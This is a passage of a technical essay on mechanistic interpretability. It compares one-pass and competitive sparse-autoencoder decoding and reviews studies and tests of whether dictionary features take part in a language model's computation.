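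These results answer the claim that no network could do this kind of decoding, but they don't show that language models do it with 100 active features. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues works only if the interference is already small. Adler and Shavit's main construction assumes that the number of active features stays fixed as the network grows. Extending it to v active features adds a factor that includes 2^v, which is about 10³⁰ for v = 100. Better constructions may exist, but these two don't settle whether a network could do the decoding in the example with 100 active features.

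The number of neurons is another constraint. One round of LCA compares the residual with every atom, which takes a million dot products in the example. As Garg and colleagues point out, a layer can compute only as many dot products as it has neurons, perhaps 16,384 in a model of this width. A network therefore couldn't copy LCA with one neuron per feature, and would have to do the correction in superposition too.

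Adler and Shavit also proved that, for the tasks they studied, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can represent exponentially many. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about two million features, ignoring the constant factor. A competitive method could therefore find features that a layer stores but that the next layer has too few neurons to process.

Evidence from trained models is limited. Hänni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 Small in which slightly changing an activation vector had very little effect on the output. Error correction would produce this result, but so could any later computation that responds weakly to small changes. Hänni and colleagues call the experiment weak evidence.

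### Does the model need to read every feature?

A model may need only some of its stored features at a given layer. If 16,384 neurons each read a different feature with a threshold of 0.5, we would expect about 11 false alarms instead of 690. Training can also adjust the directions the neurons read along. Garg and colleagues proved that features can remain linearly accessible even when their atoms nearly coincide, because the reading directions can differ from the atoms.

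Suppose a model has only the atoms φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product with (1, −4/3) is 1 for φ₁ and 0 for φ₃, so one neuron can read φ₁ without interference from φ₃. The model doesn't need competition to separate these atoms, even though they overlap heavily. A fair test should compare competition with the best single dot product, whose weights may differ from the atom itself.

Linear access doesn't show that the model uses a feature, either. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of sparse input features linearly readable. A researcher could then find a direction for "French and about cooking" even if no later layer used that combination. So Bricken and colleagues' worry about features the model doesn't use also applies to one-pass SAEs, even though a neuron could read the features those SAEs find.

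A classifier's success can also overstate what the model can compute. Hänni and colleagues showed that two features can each be separable by a threshold even though no MLP layer makes their AND separable. This can happen when the gap between the "on" and "off" cases is too small, so a feature needs a clear margin as well as correct classification to be useful for further computation.

Small errors may do little harm, since many features influence each prediction, but errors can also occur together. Li and colleagues studied a layer in which threshold units compute the AND of every pair of features. The units share feature readings, so one unusually bad reading can cause errors in many pairs at once. By their formula, an error-free result with the best single threshold requires about 13,800 dimensions when 100 of a million features are active. A narrower model might still work well on most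 inputs but make many mistakes on a few, and competitive decoding could help most on those few.

### Does better decoding preserve what the model uses?

Vompa compared three kinds of SAE on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. Each SAE used 32 active atoms and a dictionary four times as large as the activation vector. IHT-SAE starts from a one-pass code, then repeatedly uses the residual to correct the coefficients, keeping the 32 largest after each round. The added loss measures how much worse the model performs when the reconstruction replaces its activations.

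| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen, variance explained | Qwen, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| MP, 32 picks | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

On Qwen, MP-SAE added less than half as much loss as TopK, so it preserved more of the information that later layers use. Sixteen rounds of IHT increased the loss, so more iteration doesn't always help. Vompa's explanation is that a few coefficients in Qwen are extremely large, and MP can subtract them before finding smaller ones.

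The experiment doesn't show that Qwen uses the individual features in the MP code. Later layers receive the whole reconstructed vector and could read it along directions that match none of the atoms. Each SAE also learned its own dictionary, so the difference may not come from the encoder alone. Vompa says it is still unknown how much language models use linear access.

### What should happen when the codes disagree?

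The two views predict different model behavior on inputs where a one-pass code and a competitive code contain different features. For example, the input φ₁ = (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.8 with φ₃, so a one-pass encoder that scores the atoms with plain dot products activates φ₃, while LCA does not. If the model also reads φ₃ with a plain dot product, it should behave partly as if φ₃ were present. The one-pass code would then correctly describe how the model responds to the vector, even though φ₃ did not help produce it. If later layers instead remove interference, the response to φ₃ should fade, and the output should depend only on φ₁.

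Competition can also find a feature that the one-pass code misses. In the earlier colour example, with red at 1 and green at 0.4, LCA recovers green, but a ReLU neuron whose weights point along green outputs zero because the dot product is −0.1. Removing green from the input lowers the dot product to −0.5, and the neuron still outputs zero. If the model depends on this neuron to detect green, removing green should not change any behaviour specific to green. It could still have other effects, because it also shifts the dot products along other directions.

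If several layers decode the features together, removing green should change behaviour that depends on green. Green should also become easier to read with a single dot product in later layers, as those layers remove the interference from red. But a later layer could instead compute green from other tokens, so researchers would have to check that the improvement disappears when they remove green from the earlier layer.

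A model that reads only some of the features it stores would show a mixture of these results. One-pass and competitive codes should mostly agree on the features it uses, because training favors keeping those readable. They should disagree more often on the features it stores but doesn't use, and changing those should have little specific effect on the output, whichever method found them.

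## Which tests show that a feature takes part in the network's computation?

A dictionary can reconstruct activation vectors well and have features that are easy to label, yet still contain directions that the network never uses. The usual tests can rule out different mistakes. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
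| Good reconstruction | The code loses most of the vector | The atoms may be arbitrary |
| Readable explanation | The feature has no recognisable pattern | The pattern may come from the text alone |
| Accurate probing | The code lacks information about the concept | The network may ignore that information |
| Intervention on the feature | The direction has no effect on the output | Many other directions may work as well |
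| Tracing through weights, checked by intervention | The effect has nothing to do with how later layers read the direction | The network may not treat the direction as a separate unit |

Reconstruction can succeed even when almost all the atoms are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data built from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the right number of atoms and the right L0. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, but when some features were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE's recovery fell to 43%.

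### Readable features in random networks

If readable explanations depend on what a network has learned, replacing its weights with random numbers should make them worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the other weights, and a third used the models' weights from before training.

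A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but differed more clearly in smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, which destroyed the patterns in the text.

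A random network can produce readable features because its input is already structured. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have a sparse code, x = Φz + ε, and the layer multiplies them by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = (WΦ)z + Wε

If activations Φz, with dictionary Φ and sparse code z, pass through a linear layer W, the output WΦz has the same sparse code, with WΦ as the new dictionary. A feature for the word "often" could therefore survive many untrained layers. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers can preserve sparse structure despite them.

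A simple count of tokens showed that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models. Their result means that an explanation score should be compared with the score from a random network. If competition raises both scores equally, the improvement is not evidence of learned computation.

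A feature with a high explanation score can also miss many inputs similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then measured how often the new texts activated it. They studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million atoms. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that activated the feature. Such misses matter when comparing competitive codes because a competing atom can suppress a feature without changing what its remaining examples look like.

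### How well do partly random dictionaries score?

Korznikov and colleagues also kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Each SAE had 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
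| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept close to random starting directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones holds only if one picks the best restricted SAE separately for each test. The fully trained SAE had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons on Gemma and Llama, better single-feature probing in 21 and better RAVEL scores in 20. Full training usually helps, but by less than one would expect if these tests required correct features.

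The restricted SAEs also learn more than the word "random" suggests. Even with fixed atoms, the encoder can learn when to activate each one. In the second row of the table, each atom keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its start, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Because this SAE can learn a good deal about the data, its high RAVEL score does not show that arbitrary directions are enough.

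RAVEL scores also need a baseline because an intervention that changes nothing still averages about 0.5, with a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained and restricted SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test could hardly distinguish them from such an intervention. BeFOND's score of 0.827 at layer 12 is far above 0.5, but a restricted dictionary trained on the same whitened vectors would be a stricter comparison.

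### Do separate training runs agree?

Features that depend on an SAE's random starting weights are unlikely to be the only correct units of the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 atoms and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. The researchers matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. They found that 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

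With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE had no match in any of the other SAEs. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but some unmatched ones also had high scores. Longer training increased agreement and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs trained with the ‖h‖₁ penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, so part of the disagreement comes from the method.

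In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest that many unmatched features are different ways of dividing the same space. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, and found that a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% above, because they compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary and a different model.

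Removing the features that almost never reappeared across runs had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction. These features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many to compensate, but the effect was still much smaller than that of removing stable features. Although the individual directions changed between runs, together they spanned similar subspaces. Some of this overlap could be chance because the subspaces were large. Still, the result suggests that a concept may be present even when its feature has no match in another run, since the network might use a whole subspace that no single atom represents.

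Runs can also agree because they share a bias. A competitive method could look more stable than a one-pass SAE only because it always resolves the same ambiguity the same way.

### Does the code help with probing?

An SAE code is computed from the activation vector, so it can make the vector's information easier to use but can't add to it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE codes help on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activation vectors and selected the best one on validation data. They then added classifiers trained on SAE features to the pool and repeated the selection.

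The SAE classifiers were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. On average, they did not help when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw vectors.

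Some of the features chosen for these tasks only happened to correlate with the answer. For the task of detecting whether an English sentence contained "living room", the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the score on the altered texts by 0.024. Testing on altered texts can therefore expose accidental correlations that raise scores on an ordinary probing test.

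Kantamneni and colleagues used one-pass SAEs, so their results don't measure how well a competitive code would do. But the comparison with raw vectors applies to any code. In the earlier experiment on Gemma-2-2B, learned sparse coding clearly beat the SAE but barely beat the raw vectors.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Later layers multiply an activation vector by their weights, so a researcher can calculate some of a feature's effects without running the network on any text. Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) project each atom onto the output weights to find which next tokens it makes more likely. They also project it onto the next layer's attention weights, which determine which positions in the text a given position attends to and which attend to it. A similar calculation compares the encoder's directions with the token embeddings to find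 which input tokens activate a feature.

In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different spellings of one word. Liu and Deng set such features to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on texts where the features were strongly active. As a control, they removed another feature at the same position whose atom had the same length but which promoted no coherent group of tokens. Removing the chosen feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in that token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

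The results for attention were similar. Removing a feature that the weights linked to an attention head changed that head's behaviour far more than removing a matched control. For features that determined a position's query, the median ratio of the feature's effect to the control's was at least 43.

An edit that produces the effect predicted from the network's weights is stronger evidence than a successful edit alone. But it doesn't settle whether the atom is a unit of computation. A researcher could copy the output weights for the token "cold" and call the result an atom. Removing that direction would lower the score of "cold" even if the network never handled that direction separately. The method also favours features whose effects are easy to read in the next layer or at the output. LCA has no encoder weights, so only the projections of the atoms themselves are available.

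Neurons provide a useful comparison, since they are part of the network and need no dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". To test a circuit, they kept its units and replaced all the others with their average activations. Its faithfulness is

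(score with circuit − score with no units) / (score of full model − score with no units)

where the score measures the model's preference for the correct verb. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and removing it should also destroy the behaviour.

About 200 neurons came close to meeting both conditions, making the neuron circuits about as sparse as those built from SAE features. Earlier studies had mostly compared SAEs with the outputs of MLP layers. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside those layers, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance then made them about as small as SAE circuits. A small circuit of dictionary features is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary found the network's own units. But neurons aren't necessarily the right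 units for every purpose, since a neuron that matters for verb agreement may do unrelated things in other contexts.

### A fair comparison of two dictionaries

To compare competitive and one-pass dictionaries fairly, a researcher would have to remove the other differences between them. Both methods should learn from the same layer, with the same preprocessing, number of atoms and training tokens. They should have the same L0 in each test, preferably at several values, because a method can lead at one sparsity and trail at another. The comparison also needs the following controls:

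- Train each method with several seeds, and report both the variation in scores and the share of atoms that reappear.
- Repeat the training on a copy of the language model with random weights. What matters is how much each method's score improves when the network is trained.
- Test the finished dictionaries on a different kind of text. Dorrell's SAE met its optimality conditions on English web text but violated them on French and German.
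- Compare each intervention with random changes of the same size. Removing a feature with coefficient zᵢ moves the vector by a distance zᵢ, so the random change should have that length too.

The random directions should also resemble the data. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and changing them along a direction in which they hardly vary may have little effect. Korznikov and colleagues found that random atoms drawn to match this variation explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for uniformly random ones. Liu and Deng used a stricter control, another feature active at the same position.

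Vafaii and colleagues met several of these conditions when they compared BeFOND with the baselines they trained, using three to five seeds per method. The Gemma Scope SAEs kept their original preprocessing, so the comparison with them is less controlled.

Running each inference method on both trained dictionaries would help show whether an advantage comes from the atoms or from how the codes are inferred. If the dictionary trained with competition does better with both inference methods, its atoms are probably better. If competitive inference does better on both dictionaries, the advantage comes at least partly from inference.

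### Testing the inputs where the methods disagree

A more direct test of competition would use a single dictionary to find features that a one-pass encoder activates but LCA suppresses on the same input. It would then check whether the network behaves as if those features were present. Before that check, a researcher would remove the suspected competitor from the dictionary and rerun LCA. If the suppressed feature doesn't return, that competitor was not the only cause of its suppression.

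In the last section's example, the input was φ₁ = (1, 0) and the codes disagreed about φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The obvious intervention subtracts the input's match with φ₃:

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

This removes the match with φ₃ but also lowers the score of φ₁ from 1 to 0.36. If the network's behaviour changes, the weakening of φ₁ may be the cause. This problem gets worse the more two atoms overlap, and overlapping atoms are the ones on which the methods disagree.

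The researcher can limit the problem by moving the vector only at right angles to the atoms that LCA left active. If Pφᵢ is the part of φᵢ that those atoms can reconstruct, the remaining part is v = φᵢ − Pφᵢ, and the changed vector is

x′ = x − (φᵢ · x / ‖v‖²)v

In the example, x′ is (1, −1.33). The score of φ₁ is still 1, while the score of φ₃ is now zero. A trained encoder would compute each score with its own weights and offset instead of taking the dot product with φᵢ.

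Researchers should also make the same shift on inputs where both methods detect the feature. The table shows how two possible ReLU neurons in a later layer would respond.

| What the neuron computes | Input φ₁, where the codes disagree | Input φ₃, where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product with φ₃ | 0.8 → 0 | 1 → 0.2 |
| Match with φ₃ after removing interference from φ₁ | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

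The first neuron changes by 0.8 on both inputs, so the ratio of the two effects is 1. The second changes only when φ₃ is really present, so its ratio is 0. In a language model, a ratio near 1 would support the one-pass account of how the network reads the vector, and a ratio near 0 would support the competitive account.

The researcher has to choose in advance which behaviour to measure. It could be the scores of a group of tokens that the weights link to the feature but not to its competitor. However, part of the activation vector reaches the output directly, because later layers add to it instead of replacing it. Through this path, a given shift changes the token scores by about the same amount whether or not the feature was present, which would push the ratio towards 1 in any network. The researcher should therefore subtract the direct effect or measure the activity of later neurons instead.

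Large shifts can also produce vectors that never occur in the network. For one active competitor with coefficient 1 and overlap c, the shift has length c/√(1 − c²). That is 0.31 for an overlap of 0.3, but 1.33 for an overlap of 0.8, which is longer than the input. Pairs with moderate overlap are therefore safer to test. Random shifts of the same length, also at right angles to the active atoms, would show how much of the effect comes from general damage. LCA should run again after each shift, because the new vector might activate a different atom, whose effects would mix with those of the shift.

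A ratio near 1 has another possible explanation, which is absorption. If a merged dog atom has suppressed the animal atom, changing the animal direction should affect behaviour because the feature was there all along. To separate this from interference, someone would have to label the texts for the concept before seeing the results of the intervention. The likely interpretations are then:

| Does the text contain the concept? | Ratio near 0 | Ratio near 1 |
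|---|---|---|
| No | Competition removed a false alarm | The network itself responds to the overlap |
| Yes | The network doesn't use this direction for the measured behaviour on these inputs | Competition hid a feature that the network uses |
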